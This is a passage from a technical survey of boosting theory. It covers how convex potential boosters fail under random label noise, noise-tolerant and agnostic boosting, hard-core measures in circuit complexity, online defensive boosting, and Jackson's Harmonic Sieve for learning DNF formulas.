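Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, prove that no booster of this kind tolerates random label flips, however low the rate. They construct four examples for each noise rate between 0 and 1/2 and each smooth enough convex potential that falls to zero. A weighted vote can classify all four correctly, but when labels are flipped at that rate, the vote that minimises the potential gets two wrong.

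The following four examples work with 10% noise and MadaBoost's potential. The two rules are h₁, which outputs the first coordinate, and h₂, which outputs the second. Every correct label is +1, so h₁ alone is right on all four.

| Input | Copies | Name in the proof | Vote with the lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | large-margin example | 2.69 |
| (0.02, 0.10) | 1 | puller | 0.75 |
| (0.02, −0.02) | 2 | penalizers | −0.09 |

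The noise gives each input nine copies labelled +1 for every copy labelled −1. To give the three small inputs a vote of 1 using h₁ alone, α₁ would have to be about 50. The mislabelled copies of (1, 0) would then have yF = −50 and a loss of 51 each, so the α₁ that minimizes the total loss is much smaller.

Raising α₂ adds less loss, because h₂ is zero on (1, 0). Each unit of α₂ adds 0.10 to the puller's vote and subtracts 0.02 from each penalizer's. The average loss is lowest, at 0.792, when α₁ is about 2.69 and α₂ is about 7.01. Both penalizers have slightly negative votes at that point. Any vote that is right on all four examples has an average loss of at least 0.802.

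Stopping early doesn't help, because Long and Servedio can rotate the four inputs so that the booster reaches this minimum in its first round. A preset limit on the total voting weight also fails on a similar data set.

MadaBoost's potential meets all the conditions of the theorem, so capping the weights is not enough to tolerate random flips. The original MadaBoost algorithm chooses its steps a little differently, and Long and Servedio claim only that the proof strongly suggests it has the same weakness.

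Long and Servedio also tested MadaBoost on 100 data sets, each with 4,000 examples and 21 features that are either +1 or −1. A simple majority vote of the features matches every clean label. They flipped labels at a rate of 10% and ran each booster for 100 rounds. The average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost (another convex booster) and 27% for MadaBoost, so the cap helped a little, but the simple majority's error was at most about 10%. These data were built to defeat convex boosters, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary problems.

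The theorem does not apply to SmoothBoost. SmoothBoost's weight curve is also the slope of a convex function, but the algorithm gives every rule an equal vote and stops when the density is low. However, its guarantee does not cover these data. The gap r is 0.02 here, and getting all four examples right requires an error below 25%, so Servedio's formula εr/32 gives a tolerable noise rate of about 0.016%, far below 10%. The two results are compatible because Servedio's noise rate shrinks with the gap, while Long and Servedio fix the noise rate first and then choose a gap small enough to make the booster fail.

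### Is convexity to blame?

Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, blame the form of the final classifier. At each of the three distinct inputs, 90% of the noisy labels are +1. Many convex potentials come from losses that are lowest when the prediction equals this true probability, and a booster that predicted 90% everywhere would get all four examples right. A weighted vote of h₁ and h₂ can't predict 90% everywhere, because that requires the same nonzero value of F at all three inputs, and F is equal at all three only when it is zero.

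Mansour, Nock and Williamson's booster, ModaBoost, can apply each new rule to only part of the input space, so it can build decision trees as well as weighted votes. It minimises the same convex losses with trees and finds the right answers at any noise rate below one half, but with weighted votes it fails as Long and Servedio proved. The published version of their paper, *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters* (2023), says that neither the loss nor the algorithm is at fault. The 2022 version is more cautious and warns against blaming the class of classifiers alone.

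The cautious version seems right to me as a reading of the mathematics, since the failure takes both ingredients.

On the noisy data, h₁ by itself makes the fewest mistakes of any weighted vote, so a booster that minimised the number of mistakes instead of a convex loss would choose it. Long and Servedio had noted that a booster free to choose any F could penalise all errors equally.

Richer classifiers also need more data. Mansour and colleagues assume that the training set covers the whole domain, so every leaf of a tree can collect many copies of one input. With 10% label noise, a leaf that holds one example gets the wrong label 10% of the time, and a leaf that takes the majority of three still gets it wrong 2.8% of the time. The original theorem still applies to boosting that combines simple rules into a weighted vote.

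### Sorting examples by the rules' answers

Long and Servedio (2008), in *Martingale Boosting*, avoid the problem by sorting examples into bins instead of weighting them by past mistakes.

1. Put each example in a bin according to how many of the rules it has met so far answered +1.
2. Run the weak learner separately on each bin.
3. Apply each bin's new rule to the examples in that bin, and sort them again.
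4. After T stages, answer +1 if at least half of the rules that the example met answered +1.

Suppose that every rule is right with probability at least 1/2 + γ on the positive examples in its bin, and with at least the same probability on the negative ones. Positive examples then drift towards the bins with many +1 answers, and negative examples drift the other way. The error after T stages is at most exp(−γ²T/2), a bound that falls below 5% after 600 stages when γ is 0.1. Those stages use about 180,000 rules, although each example passes through only 600 of them.

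Flipping an example's label doesn't change its bin, because the bin depends only on the input and the rules' answers. So before any balancing, every bin has the same flip rate as the original data. In AdaBoost and SmoothBoost, by contrast, an example's weight depends on its label.

The labels do matter in one step, when the booster balances each bin before running the weak learner. It does this because an ordinary weak learner can get its advantage by favouring the more common label. The balancing procedure comes from an earlier noise-tolerant booster by Kalai and Servedio. Take a bin of 1,000 examples in which 30% are truly positive and 10% of the labels are flipped. On average, 340 examples have the label +1 and 660 have −1. The booster discards two thirds of the 660 and flips about 18% of the labels on the 340. This leaves 560 examples, half of them truly positive, with a flip rate of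 about 21% in both halves. The flip rate has roughly doubled, but the noise is still random classification noise, which the weak learner can handle.

If only 10% of the bin were truly positive, 90 positive examples and 90 flipped negative ones would have the label +1. That label would carry no information, and balancing the bin would produce a flip rate of one half. The booster therefore stops dividing a bin when the share of its rarer class is close to η, and gives every example in it the more common label.

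The resulting error on the true labels is at most η + τ, for any τ above zero. This is nearly the best possible, because Kalai and Servedio proved that if one-way functions exist, no efficient booster that uses the weak learner as a black box can always get below η. On the four examples above, one mistake would be an error of 25%, so an error near 10% means no mistakes.

Martingale boosting requires a stronger weak learner in return, one that tolerates random label flips at any rate below one half, even on distributions that are not smooth. For τ = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, the proof uses 3,276 stages and runs the learner on bins that may contain as few as three inputs in a billion.

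Under Massart noise, the flip rate can differ from input to input, and the learner is given only an upper bound, η. *Boosting in the Presence of Massart Noise* (2021) gives a booster whose error is η plus a small multiple of η, and proves that no black-box booster can do significantly better if one-way functions exist. This guarantee depends on the highest flip rate, not the average, so if some inputs have a flip rate of 30% but the average is only 0.3%, the guaranteed error is still about 30%.

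The lower bound relies on an unhelpful weak learner that returns the constant hypothesis −1 whenever that hypothesis is right often enough. The booster can prevent this only by putting more weight on examples labelled +1, which include negative examples whose labels were flipped.

### When no rule fits the data

Agnostic learning makes no assumption about where the labels come from. They may be noisy, or the true pattern may lie outside the learner's class of rules. The learner aims for an error close to opt, the error of the best rule in the class.

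Gavinsky applies AdaFlat to this setting. Suppose that opt is 2% and that, on any distribution, the weak learner's error is within β = 10 percentage points of the best rule's. One run on the original data then has an error of up to 12%. By the η/κ bound, the examples that the best rule misses hold at most 0.02/κ of the weight, so the weak learner's advantage is at least

0.5 − 0.1 − 0.02/κ.

This is positive when κ is above 0.05, so boosting can bring the error down to just over 5%. In general, the final error is at most opt/(1/2 − β) + ζ, and AdaFlat needs at most 1/(4ζ²(1/2 − β)²) rounds. For ζ = 0.01, that is 15,625 rounds.

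Boosting gives a better guarantee than a single run only when opt is small, below about 6.7% for β = 0.1. If opt is 10%, a single run has an error of at most 20%, while the bound after boosting is 25%. Even with β = 0, the bound after boosting is twice opt. Gavinsky shows that his result is within a factor of two of the best that boosting by reweighting can achieve.

### Changing labels instead of weights

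Kanade and Kalai (2009), in *Potential-Based Agnostic Boosting*, showed how to get close to opt itself. They compute a weight w between 0 and 1 for each example from a capped curve like MadaBoost's, but they use it to change the example's label. Each label is kept with probability (1 + w)/2 and flipped otherwise, so an example of weight 1 always keeps its label and an example of weight 0 gets a uniformly random one. The average new label is w times the old one.

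Rule A from earlier is right on 600 of 1,000 examples. Suppose the weights of those 600 have fallen to 0.5 while the other 400 still have weight 1. The table compares reweighting with relabelling for this case.

| | Reweighting | Relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| The 600 examples that A got right | 300/700, or 43%, of the weight | about 450 keep their label and 150 change |
| The 400 examples that A got wrong | 400/700, or 57%, of the weight | all keep their label |
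| A's new accuracy | 43% | 45% |
| Share of each input | changes | stays at 0.1% |

Both methods make A worse than guessing, but relabelling keeps the original distribution of inputs in every round. *Distribution-Specific Agnostic Boosting* (Feldman, 2010) also changes only the labels, so a weak learner that works under one distribution, such as the uniform one, is enough to learn well under that distribution.

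The cap on the weights also explains why relabelling can reach opt. Let c be the best rule and g the current vote, and suppose that g's error is higher than c's by Δ. Every example that g gets wrong has weight 1, and every example that it gets right has weight at most 1. The examples that only c gets right therefore have weight 1, and those that only g gets right have weight at most 1, so c's correlation with the new labels is at least 2Δ higher than g's.

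So either c has a correlation of at least Δ, which the weak learner can use, or g has a correlation of −Δ or less, and the booster can improve the vote by adding the opposite of g. The booster stops making progress only when Δ reaches the limit set by the weak learner's accuracy. Without a cap on the weights, some would exceed 1, and (1 + w)/2 would not be a probability.

Relabelling has the drawback of weakening the signal. A rule's correlation with the new labels is its correlation under reweighting times the density. At density 0.05, a correlation of 0.2 shrinks to 0.01, and even a rule that matches every original label agrees with only 52.5% of the new ones. The number of examples needed to detect a correlation grows with its inverse square, so the learner needs 400 times as many as it would under reweighting. Filtering would need 20 draws for each example it keeps, so relabelling takes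 about 20 times as many draws as filtering.

Earlier agnostic boosters needed roughly the square of the number of examples that an exhaustive search for the best rule needs. Ghai and Singh (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Agnostic Boosting*, narrowed this gap by reusing examples across rounds. Their 2025 method matches the search in the number of labelled examples it needs, but it also uses unlabelled inputs.

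### Smooth boosting for multi-index models

Relabelling suits a learner that needs familiar inputs but can cope with labels that are almost random. Other learners can cope with unfamiliar inputs but need labels that are further from random. *Robust Learning of Multi-Index Models under Logconcave Distributions via Weak Partial Learners* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2026) uses smooth reweighting for a learner of this second kind. A multi-index model is a function that depends on its input only through a few directions, such as the intersection of two halfspaces.

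Their booster needs a weak learner for data in which only some examples have labels. Such a learner is enough because each distribution a smooth booster uses amounts to the original distribution restricted to an event that is not too unlikely. If the weak learner works whenever the noise rate is below 1/C, the final error is at most (C/2)·opt + ε. In the example above, with opt = 2% and β = 10%, the weak learner works at noise rates below 40%, so C is 2.5. The bound is then 2.5% plus ε, half of Gavinsky's 5%.

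Restricting a log-concave distribution to an event usually makes it no longer log-concave, and the weak learner depends on log-concavity. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore compare the labelled inputs with all the inputs. If the two differ noticeably in their moments (the averages of powers such as squares and cubes) along some direction, they split the space along that direction and repeat the comparison in each part. If the event has probability κ, no region can be more than 1/κ times as common among the labelled inputs as among all inputs. Because of this smoothness, a polynomial number of regions is enough, and in most of them the two distributions are similar enough for the weak learner to succeed.

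For functions of a fixed number of halfspaces under any log-concave distribution, the method reaches error (1 + c)·opt + ε for any c > 0. The number of examples it needs is polynomial in the dimension and 1/ε. Its running time is polynomial in the dimension and slightly more than polynomial in 1/ε. Polynomial regression, the only earlier general method, takes time doubly exponential in a power of 1/ε. The result is new even for intersections of two halfspaces with clean labels.

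## Getting a dense hard-core measure from a failed run

A round in which the weak learner finds no good rule is a setback in learning, but it can be the goal in complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem requires. This is because the measure from that round identifies a large set of hard inputs.

The rules here are circuits. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which combines two bits into one, and its size is the number of gates. A function f labels every string of n bits with +1 or −1. Suppose that every circuit of size s disagrees with f on at least a fraction δ of the 2ⁿ strings. Different circuits may fail on different strings, but by Impagliazzo's hard-core theorem, there is a single measure of density at least δ on which every circuit of some smaller size s′ does barely better than guessing.

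### The proof

Kale (2007), in *Boosting and hard-core set constructions*, derives the theorem directly from a smooth booster. The training set consists of all 2ⁿ strings with their labels, and κ equals δ. The weak learner searches through every circuit of size s′ for one with an advantage of at least γ under the current weights.

1. Suppose that this search succeeds in every round. The booster then finishes within some number of rounds T, and the vote of its circuits misclassifies fewer than a share δ of the strings.
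2. The vote is itself a circuit. It consists of at most T circuits of size s′, plus about five gates per circuit to count the votes.
3. If s′ is slightly less than s/T, the whole vote has size at most s. But every circuit of size s errs on at least a share δ of the strings, so this vote cannot exist.
4. The search must therefore fail in some round.

The measure in the failing round has density at least δ, because a smooth booster never gives the learner a sparser one. No circuit of size s′ has an advantage of γ on this measure, so it is the hard-core measure.

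The search and an exact projection over 2ⁿ strings would both take far too long to be practical, but that doesn't matter for proving that the measure exists. Barak and colleagues also prove a version in which every step is efficient. If a fast algorithm can find a good small circuit for every dense measure, their algorithm combines those circuits into an accurate one. It uses approximate projections and takes about 1,200 rounds for δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.1.

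### What AdaBoost's failure would show

AdaBoost reaches the same training error in fewer rounds, and the argument by contradiction also works with it. Some round must fail, but that round's distribution may put most of its weight on a few strings.

With n = 20, there are 1,048,576 strings. If every circuit has an advantage of exactly 0.1, AdaBoost puts about 46% of its weight on any 100 strings that the circuits miss 38 times in a row. If the search for the next circuit fails at that point, it shows only that no small circuit predicts well on a distribution with nearly half its weight on 100 of about a million strings. A smooth booster with κ = 0.05 must put weight on at least 52,429 strings.

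The existence of a hard distribution with no minimum density is also a weaker claim than our original assumption that circuits fail on at least 5% of strings. AdaBoost eventually makes no mistakes if its weak learner keeps succeeding, so such a distribution exists whenever every vote of small circuits is wrong on at least one string.

Density matters in the theorem's original application, a proof of Yao's XOR lemma. The lemma turns a mildly hard function f into a very hard one by multiplying its labels on many random strings. If at least one of the strings is in a hard-core set, small circuits can do little better than guess its label, and so little better than guess the product. With 100 random strings and a set of density 0.05, the chance that none is in the set is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. If the set contains only 100 of a million possible strings, that chance is 99%, and the product is barely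 harder to compute than f.

### Density and circuit size

The weight limit determines the density of the hard-core measure, and the number of rounds determines how much smaller s′ is than s. The table covers the case where every circuit of a million gates errs on at least 5% of the strings, and a circuit counts as better than guessing if its advantage is at least 0.1.

| Booster | Most rounds | Density of the failing measure | Gates in s′ |
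|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothBoost | 4,216 | at least 0.05 | about 230 |
| Kale's projection booster | 600 | at least 0.05 | about 1,660 |
| AdaBoost | 150 | no guarantee | about 6,660 |

So with the projection booster, there is a measure of density at least 0.05 on which every circuit of about 1,660 gates is right on less than 60% of the weight. (Kale's own theorem needs about 2,400 rounds, because it also gives the vote a margin, which this proof doesn't use.)

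Up to constant factors, s′ is δγ²s with SmoothBoost and γ²s/log(1/δ) with projection, so the difference grows as δ shrinks. When δ = 0.001 and s is a million gates, s′ is about 720 gates with projection and fewer than five with SmoothBoost, which is too few to count the votes.

Nisan found a proof that doesn't use boosting, which Impagliazzo included in his paper. *Universal Hardness From Masking Channels* (2026) lists it among three broad approaches to the theorem. The proof treats the problem as a game in which one player picks a circuit of size s′ and the other picks a measure of density at least 0.04. Suppose every such measure has a circuit with an advantage of at least 0.1. Then, by the min-max theorem of game theory, some random mixture of circuits has that advantage on all of these measures at once.

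A string is bad if a circuit drawn from the mixture is right on it less than 60% of the time. Bad strings must make up less than 4% of the total, since otherwise the mixture would fail on the uniform distribution over them. On any other string, a vote of 231 circuits drawn at random from the mixture is wrong with probability at most 1%. So the vote of some particular set of 231 circuits is wrong on fewer than 5% of the strings, which is impossible if s′ is slightly less than s/231.

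This proof loses a fifth of the density, and it loses less circuit size than the projection booster does. But it does not show how to find the mixture, whereas a booster constructs its measures one after another.

### From a measure to a set

Applications often need a set of hard strings instead of a measure. We can get one by including each string x independently with probability M(x). The expected size of the set is |M|, so a measure of density 0.05 gives a set with about 5% of the strings.

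A circuit's accuracy on the random set is usually close to its accuracy under the measure. But the set must be hard for all small circuits at once, so the chance that any given circuit deviates much must be far smaller than one over the number of circuits. For n = 40, there are at most about e^212,000 circuits of 10,000 gates. If a circuit has an advantage below 0.1 under the measure, then by Hoeffding's inequality the chance that its advantage on the set exceeds about 0.11 is at most roughly e^−2,200,000. Almost every random set is therefore hard for all of these circuits.

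With n = 20 the same bound is only about e^−2, and the argument fails. The version of the theorem in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan, 2023) includes this condition by requiring the number of circuits to be at most exponential in the product of the number of strings, the square of the permitted advantage and the square of the density. With more circuits than this, the measure is still hard-core, but sampling from it may not yield a hard-core set.

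### Why the best density is 2δ

When γ is close to zero, the density of a hard-core measure can't exceed 2δ. Suppose the best small circuit errs on 5% of all strings, so δ = 0.05. If a measure had density 0.12 and every small circuit were wrong on half of its weight, each circuit would be wrong on at least 6% of all strings, because no string has weight above 1. That contradicts the 5% error, so no such measure can exist. When γ is 0.1, a circuit may be wrong on as little as 40% of the weight, and the limit is 0.05/0.4 = 0.125.

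Impagliazzo's construction gives density δ. Holenstein reached 2δ in 2005, as Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) recount in *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*. To reach 2δ with a booster, we need to run it with κ = 2δ and still end with an error below δ, but the majority vote only guarantees an error below 2δ.

Barak and colleagues explain why Holenstein's method works with their circuits. The relative-entropy proof for the projection booster took E to be the set of strings that the vote gets wrong, but it used only the fact that at most half of the answers on E were right. The same proof therefore shows that, on every set of density κ, more than half of the circuits' answers are right on average, which is stronger than a bound on the majority's errors.

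For example, let κ be 0.1. Suppose that 49% of the circuits are right on each string in a set that contains 9% of all strings, and that at least 62% are right on every other string. The average on the worst tenth is about 50.3%, as the proof requires, but a majority vote is wrong on every string in the set.

With a threshold of 55%, the vote answers +1 only if at least 55% of the circuits do, so it answers −1 on all of the nearly tied strings. With a threshold of 45%, it answers +1 on all of them. Both votes still get the rest right, and one of them is right on at least half of the nearly tied strings, so that vote errs on at most 4.5% of all strings. For other patterns of votes, a threshold drawn at random from a suitable range has an expected error below κ/2, so some fixed threshold in that range also has an error below κ/2.

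For δ = 0.05, the booster now runs with κ = 0.1 and needs 461 rounds instead of 600. The hard-core measure is twice as dense, and s′ rises from about 1,660 gates to about 2,160. *Most Juntas Saturate the Hardcore Lemma* (Kumar, 2025) states that Holenstein's original version reduced the circuit size by a factor of order n/γ².

Changing the threshold also removes the factor of two from Gavinsky's bound for agnostic learning. The best rule, with error opt, beats random guessing on every measure whose density is above 2·opt. A booster whose weak learner finds nearly the best rule can therefore run with κ just above 2·opt, and the right threshold brings the error down to about opt. Feldman shows in *Distribution-Specific Agnostic Boosting* that hard-core constructions with optimal density are agnostic boosters in general.

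### The loss in circuit size is unavoidable

Every version so far reduces the circuit size by a factor of at least order 1/γ², and applications often need a small γ. In the XOR example with γ = 0.1, the proof only limits small circuits to an accuracy of about 60.3% on the product. With γ = 0.01, the limit falls to about 51.3%, but the projection booster then needs about 60,000 rounds, which reduces a circuit size of a million gates to about a dozen.

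Lu, Tsai and Wu showed in 2011 that a broad class of proofs that proceed by contradiction must lose a factor of 1/γ². Trevisan had asked whether the theorem itself requires the loss, whatever the proof. Blanc and colleagues answered that it does. For any γ and large enough s, they prove that there is a function with two properties:

- Every circuit of size s errs on at least 1% of the inputs.
- On every set of constant density, some circuit of size O(γ²s) has an advantage of at least γ.

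The core of their proof uses a simpler measure of complexity, the number of input bits a rule reads. The function is the majority of k bits, each +1 or −1.

A rule that reads only half of the bits can't do much better than 75% on majority. Its best strategy is to answer with the majority of the bits it sees. This answer is wrong when the sum of the unseen bits has the opposite sign from the sum of the seen bits and is larger in size. Each condition holds with probability about one half, so the rule errs on about a quarter of the inputs.

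Yet a single bit has some advantage on every dense measure. The correlation between bit xᵢ and the majority is the weighted average of xᵢ times the majority. Adding this up over all k bits gives the weighted average of the total x₁ + … + xₖ times its own sign, which is the average size of the total. At least one bit therefore has a correlation of

(average of |x₁ + … + xₖ|)/k.

A measure under which no single bit predicts well has to favour inputs whose totals are close to zero, and there aren't enough of them to make up a dense measure. Any particular total occurs on at most about a 0.8/√k fraction of the inputs. For k = 10,001, totals of +1 and −1 together account for only 1.6%. A measure of density 0.05 has to include totals with absolute values up to 7, even if it includes the smallest ones first.

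| Density of the measure | Smallest possible average of \|total\|, k = 10,001 | Advantage of the best single bit, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (all inputs) | 79.8 | 0.0040 |
| 0.5 | 32.5 | 0.0016 |
| 0.05 | 3.2 | 0.00016 |

At a fixed density, the advantage shrinks only as 1/√k, and at density 0.5 it is about 0.16/√k. With γ set to this value, a single bit is enough for an advantage of γ on any measure of density 0.5. But a rule needs more than k/2 bits to go much beyond 75% accuracy on all inputs, and k/2 is proportional to 1/γ².

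Blanc and colleagues get from bits to circuits by using the hidden tables from the discussion of sample sizes. Each of the k bits becomes a table entry selected by its own block of n input bits. A circuit of order 2ⁿ/n gates can compute any one table, and most tables need that many. Each table has equally many +1 and −1 entries, so a dense measure on the long inputs gives an equally dense one on the k table entries. A circuit large enough to compute one table can therefore get an advantage of order 1/√k on that measure.

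It is harder to show that high accuracy takes about k tables' worth of gates. A circuit might save gates by approximating every table instead of computing some of them exactly. Blanc and colleagues count a correlation of α with a table as using α² of the gates for the full table. They then replace the approximation with a scheme that computes each table exactly with probability α² and ignores it otherwise. The expected gate count stays the same and the expected error at most doubles, so approximating the tables saves at most a constant factor.

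The tables also have to differ. If every block used the same table, a circuit could look up all k entries with about as many gates as it needs for one, by a theorem Uhlig proved in 1974.

Lu, Tsai and Wu had thought an unconditional result like this was far out of reach, because it seemed to require proving that a specific function needs large circuits. Blanc and colleagues avoid this with a counting argument. There are too few circuits of size s to approximate every choice of tables, so some choice must be hard, but the proof doesn't identify one.

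Kumar gives a much shorter proof that uses a random function of the first k input bits. Most such functions need circuits of order 2ᵏ/k gates for any reasonable accuracy. To get a small advantage, a circuit can divide the k-bit strings into groups of 16 and store only the more common label in each group. The more common of 16 random labels is correct for about 59.8% of the group on average, so a table one-sixteenth the size gives an advantage of nearly 0.1. In general, groups of about 0.16/γ² strings give an advantage of γ.

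This fails for functions such as parity, which can have equally many labels of each kind in every group. Andreev, Clementi and Rolim (1997) solve this by multiplying the labels by those of a random-looking function with a very small circuit. If that function is chosen suitably, a constant share of the groups become uneven enough. Kumar extends the method to arbitrary distributions, so his functions have no hard distribution, dense or not, for circuits of size O(γ²s).

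His result also covers a much wider range of circuit sizes. The theorem of Blanc and colleagues applies to sizes up to order 2^(γ²n)/(γ²n), a range that is empty for 100-bit inputs and γ = 0.1. Kumar's applies up to order 2ⁿ/n, though s has to be slightly larger than 1/γ². It is still not known whether the projection booster's other factor, log(1/δ), is also necessary. That factor is only about 3 at δ = 0.05.

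### A hard-core measure from a forecaster's mistakes

The proofs above rerun a learner on one measure after another. Noarov and Roth's *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting* gets a hard-core measure from a single pass over a stream of data. In each round, a forecaster sees information x, announces a probability p that the outcome Y will be 1, and then learns whether Y is 1 or 0. An adversary may choose the whole sequence and react to earlier forecasts.

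Each round gets the weight w = |Y − p|, where Y is the outcome and p is the forecast. A round with a forecast of 0.9 gets weight 0.1 if the outcome is 1 and weight 0.9 if it is 0. If the forecaster guessed 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, w would be the probability of a wrong guess, so the density of this measure equals the forecaster's expected error rate.

Write the label as y = 2Y − 1, which is +1 or −1. If Y = 1, then wy = 1 − p, and if Y = 0, then wy = −p. In both cases

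wy = Y − p.

For any rule h with outputs between −1 and +1, the sum of w·y·h(x) over all rounds therefore equals the sum of (Y − p)·h(x). The first sum is h's correlation with the labels under the mistake weights, times the total weight. The second measures how well h predicts the forecaster's errors, so if no rule in the class can predict them, no rule in the class beats guessing under the mistake weights.

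The simplest case is a sequence of fair coin tosses. A forecaster who always announces 0.5 gives every round a weight of 0.5, so the measure has density 0.5. No rule correlates with the outcomes except by chance.

Noarov and Roth's algorithm, the Defensive Booster, makes its errors unpredictable with the help of one online learner for the class of weak rules. In each round the learner produces a number ĥ, its prediction of the direction of the forecast error. The booster combines this with a check of the forecasts against their own past errors, which gives a function

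F(μ) = aĥ + bμ,

where μ = 2p − 1 is the forecast on a scale from −1 to +1, and a and b come from earlier rounds. It chooses a μ at which F is zero. If there is none, it chooses +1 when F is positive and −1 when F is negative. The product F(μ)·(y − μ) is then never positive, whatever the outcome, so the two checks together can't accumulate evidence against the forecasts.

Let ρ be the error rate after T rounds. Noarov and Roth prove that no rule's correlation under the mistake weights exceeds

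A/√(ρT) + B/(2ρT),

where A and B are constants that depend on the online learner. Suppose that A is 10, B is 20, and the forecaster still has an error rate of 20% after 100,000 rounds. The bound is then about 0.071. The mistake weights have density 0.2, and no rule in the class is right on more than about 53.6% of the weight. Persistent error thus comes with a dense measure that explains it.

The same bound shows when the error must fall. Suppose that on every reweighting of the rounds with density at least ρ₀, some rule has an advantage of at least γ, and so a correlation of at least 2γ. If ρ is above ρ₀, the bound must be at least 2γ. The error rate is therefore at most the largest of

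ρ₀, A²/(γ²T) and B/(2γT).

Reaching a target error ε takes on the order of 1/(γ²ε) rounds if the condition holds at a density proportional to ε. (Noarov and Roth write γ for the correlation, so their formulas have different constants.) Beygelzimer, Kale and Luo proved in 2015 that this rate is the best possible in their model of online boosting, although the Defensive Booster uses a different kind of learner.

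The rate requires the learner's regret, the amount by which it falls short of the best single rule, to grow with the square root of the sum of squared forecast errors. A forecaster that is usually right has small errors, so this sum grows slowly. If regret grew with √T instead, as in the more common guarantee, the number of rounds would be of order 1/(γ²ε²).

Suitable learners exist for finite classes of rules and for linear rules of bounded length. The learner itself doesn't have to beat random guessing. The class must contain the opposite of each rule, which is easy to arrange. The condition on the advantages applies to the sequence that occurs during the run, so nobody can check it in advance.

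Noarov and Roth tested the booster on an artificial stream of 3,000 rounds, with 100 useful rules mixed with their opposites. On half of the rounds all 100 useful rules are right, and on each of the other rounds exactly 58 are right. The Defensive Booster made mistakes on 0.26% of the rounds, averaged over 20 runs, compared with 0.68% for the online version of SmoothBoost by Chen and colleagues, 0.41% for the best of the other boosters, and 18.3% for a single unboosted classifier. The guarantee is far weaker than this result. Because A is at least 4 and the advantage here is 0.08, the proven upper bound on the error rate after 3,000 rounds is no lower than 83%.

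A second artificial stream tested the hard-core measure. About 65% of its outcomes followed a noisy linear rule, and the rest were coin tosses. The density of the mistake weights stayed well above zero, while the best rule's correlation under those weights kept falling.

Noarov and Roth compared the methods on four real data sets by average squared forecast error. The table shows the Defensive Booster beside the best competitor, which was always a weighted combination of four online boosters with 100 learners each.

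| Data set | Defensive Booster | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity price movements | 0.0772 | 0.1006 |
| Office occupancy | 0.0071 | 0.0101 |
| Flight delays | 0.2094 | 0.2094 |
| Bank marketing | 0.0800 | 0.0790 |

The individual ensembles took 20 to 66 times as long per round as the Defensive Booster, which maintains only one learner. No method was tuned to a particular data set, so a tuned competitor might do better. On the electricity data, an online version of AdaBoost made fewer classification mistakes.

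Another variant runs a number of learners that grows with log T and gives both guarantees for every stretch of consecutive rounds, up to logarithmic factors. If the error stays high during one stretch, the mistake weights from those rounds alone form a hard-core measure. This lets a user see when the weak rules stopped being good enough, even if they were adequate over the whole sequence.

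## Boosting a judge that is reliable only on ordinary mixes of cases

For some problems, the only known weak learner works on distributions close to the ordinary one, so boosting succeeds only if the booster keeps its distributions close to it too. The standard example is learning DNF formulas, which are ORs of ANDs, where each AND is called a term. *The Harmonic Sieve* (Jackson, 1995) gives a three-term example from a US tax guide. For 1994, people could file as single if they had never married, or if they had married and were legally separated, or if they had married, were widowed before 1994 and did not remarry that year.

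Each input is a string of n bits, and the learner can request the correct label of any input it chooses. It must find a rule that is right on all but a fraction ε of the 2ⁿ inputs, for example 1%. Jackson gave the first algorithm that does this for every DNF formula in time polynomial in n, the number of terms and 1/ε.

### A useful parity under every distribution

The weak rules are parities. Each parity is defined by a subset of the n bits, and its output χ is −1 if an odd number of those bits are 1 and +1 if an even number are.

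Take any distribution D and a formula with s terms, and let p be the weight of the inputs on which the formula is true. Each of these inputs makes at least one term true, so some term T is true on at least p/s of the weight. Suppose that T is "bit 1 and bit 2". The expression

(1 − χ₁ − χ₂ + χ₁₂)/4

equals 1 when both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. A term with k bits is likewise an average of 2ᵏ parities, some with a minus sign. The label is +1 wherever T is true, so the correlation between the label and this average is T's share of the weight, which is at least p/s. At least one of the parities, or its opposite, must therefore have a correlation of at least p/s.

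If p is small, the rule that always answers −1 does better, with a correlation of 1 − 2p. The two bounds both equal 1/(2s + 1) when p = s/(2s + 1). So under every distribution, some parity or its opposite has a correlation of at least 1/(2s + 1) with the formula.

For the tax formula this is 1/7, so the parity is right on at least 57.1% of the weight. Klivans and Sherstov (2005) give 1/(2s + 1) as the advantage in *The Harmonic Sieve*, a set of lecture notes on Jackson's algorithm, but it is the correlation, which is twice the advantage.

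### Why the search needs smooth weights

This bound does not depend on smoothness. The difficulty is finding the parity, because with 100 bits there are about 10³⁰ of them.

Under the uniform distribution, an algorithm by Kushilevitz and Mansour finds the parity by deciding, one bit at a time, whether the parity uses that bit. For each partial choice, it estimates the sum of the squared correlations of all parities that fit the choice, and drops the choice if the sum is below θ², where θ is the target correlation. The squared correlations of all 2ⁿ parities add up to 1, so at most 1/θ² choices survive each step, which is 49 for the tax formula.

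For another distribution D, Jackson runs the search on the function

g(x) = 2ⁿD(x)f(x),

where f(x) is the correct label. The uniform average of g times a parity equals the label's correlation with that parity under D. The size of g(x) is the multiple of its uniform share that D gives to x, so it is at most 1/κ if D is κ-smooth. The squared correlations then add up to at most 1/κ, and with κ = 0.05, at most 980 choices survive each step.

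Now suppose D is uniform on a million of the 2¹⁰⁰ inputs. The function g is about 10²⁴ on those inputs and zero on the rest, and a search that samples inputs at random will almost certainly never find one of them. Jackson's time bound is polynomial in the largest value of g, so it is too large to be useful here.

There may be no efficient weak learner for DNF formulas that works under every distribution. Boosting would turn such a learner into a strong one, and Jackson shares the common view that no efficient algorithm can learn DNF formulas under every distribution.

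### How smooth Jackson's booster is

The search needs the value of D(x) at inputs it chooses, so random examples from D are not enough. Jackson's booster therefore gives the learner D as a function it can evaluate. The booster computes each weight from the earlier rules' outputs and estimates the factor that scales the weights to sum to 1. An error in this factor multiplies all the correlations by the same number, so it doesn't change which parity correlates best.

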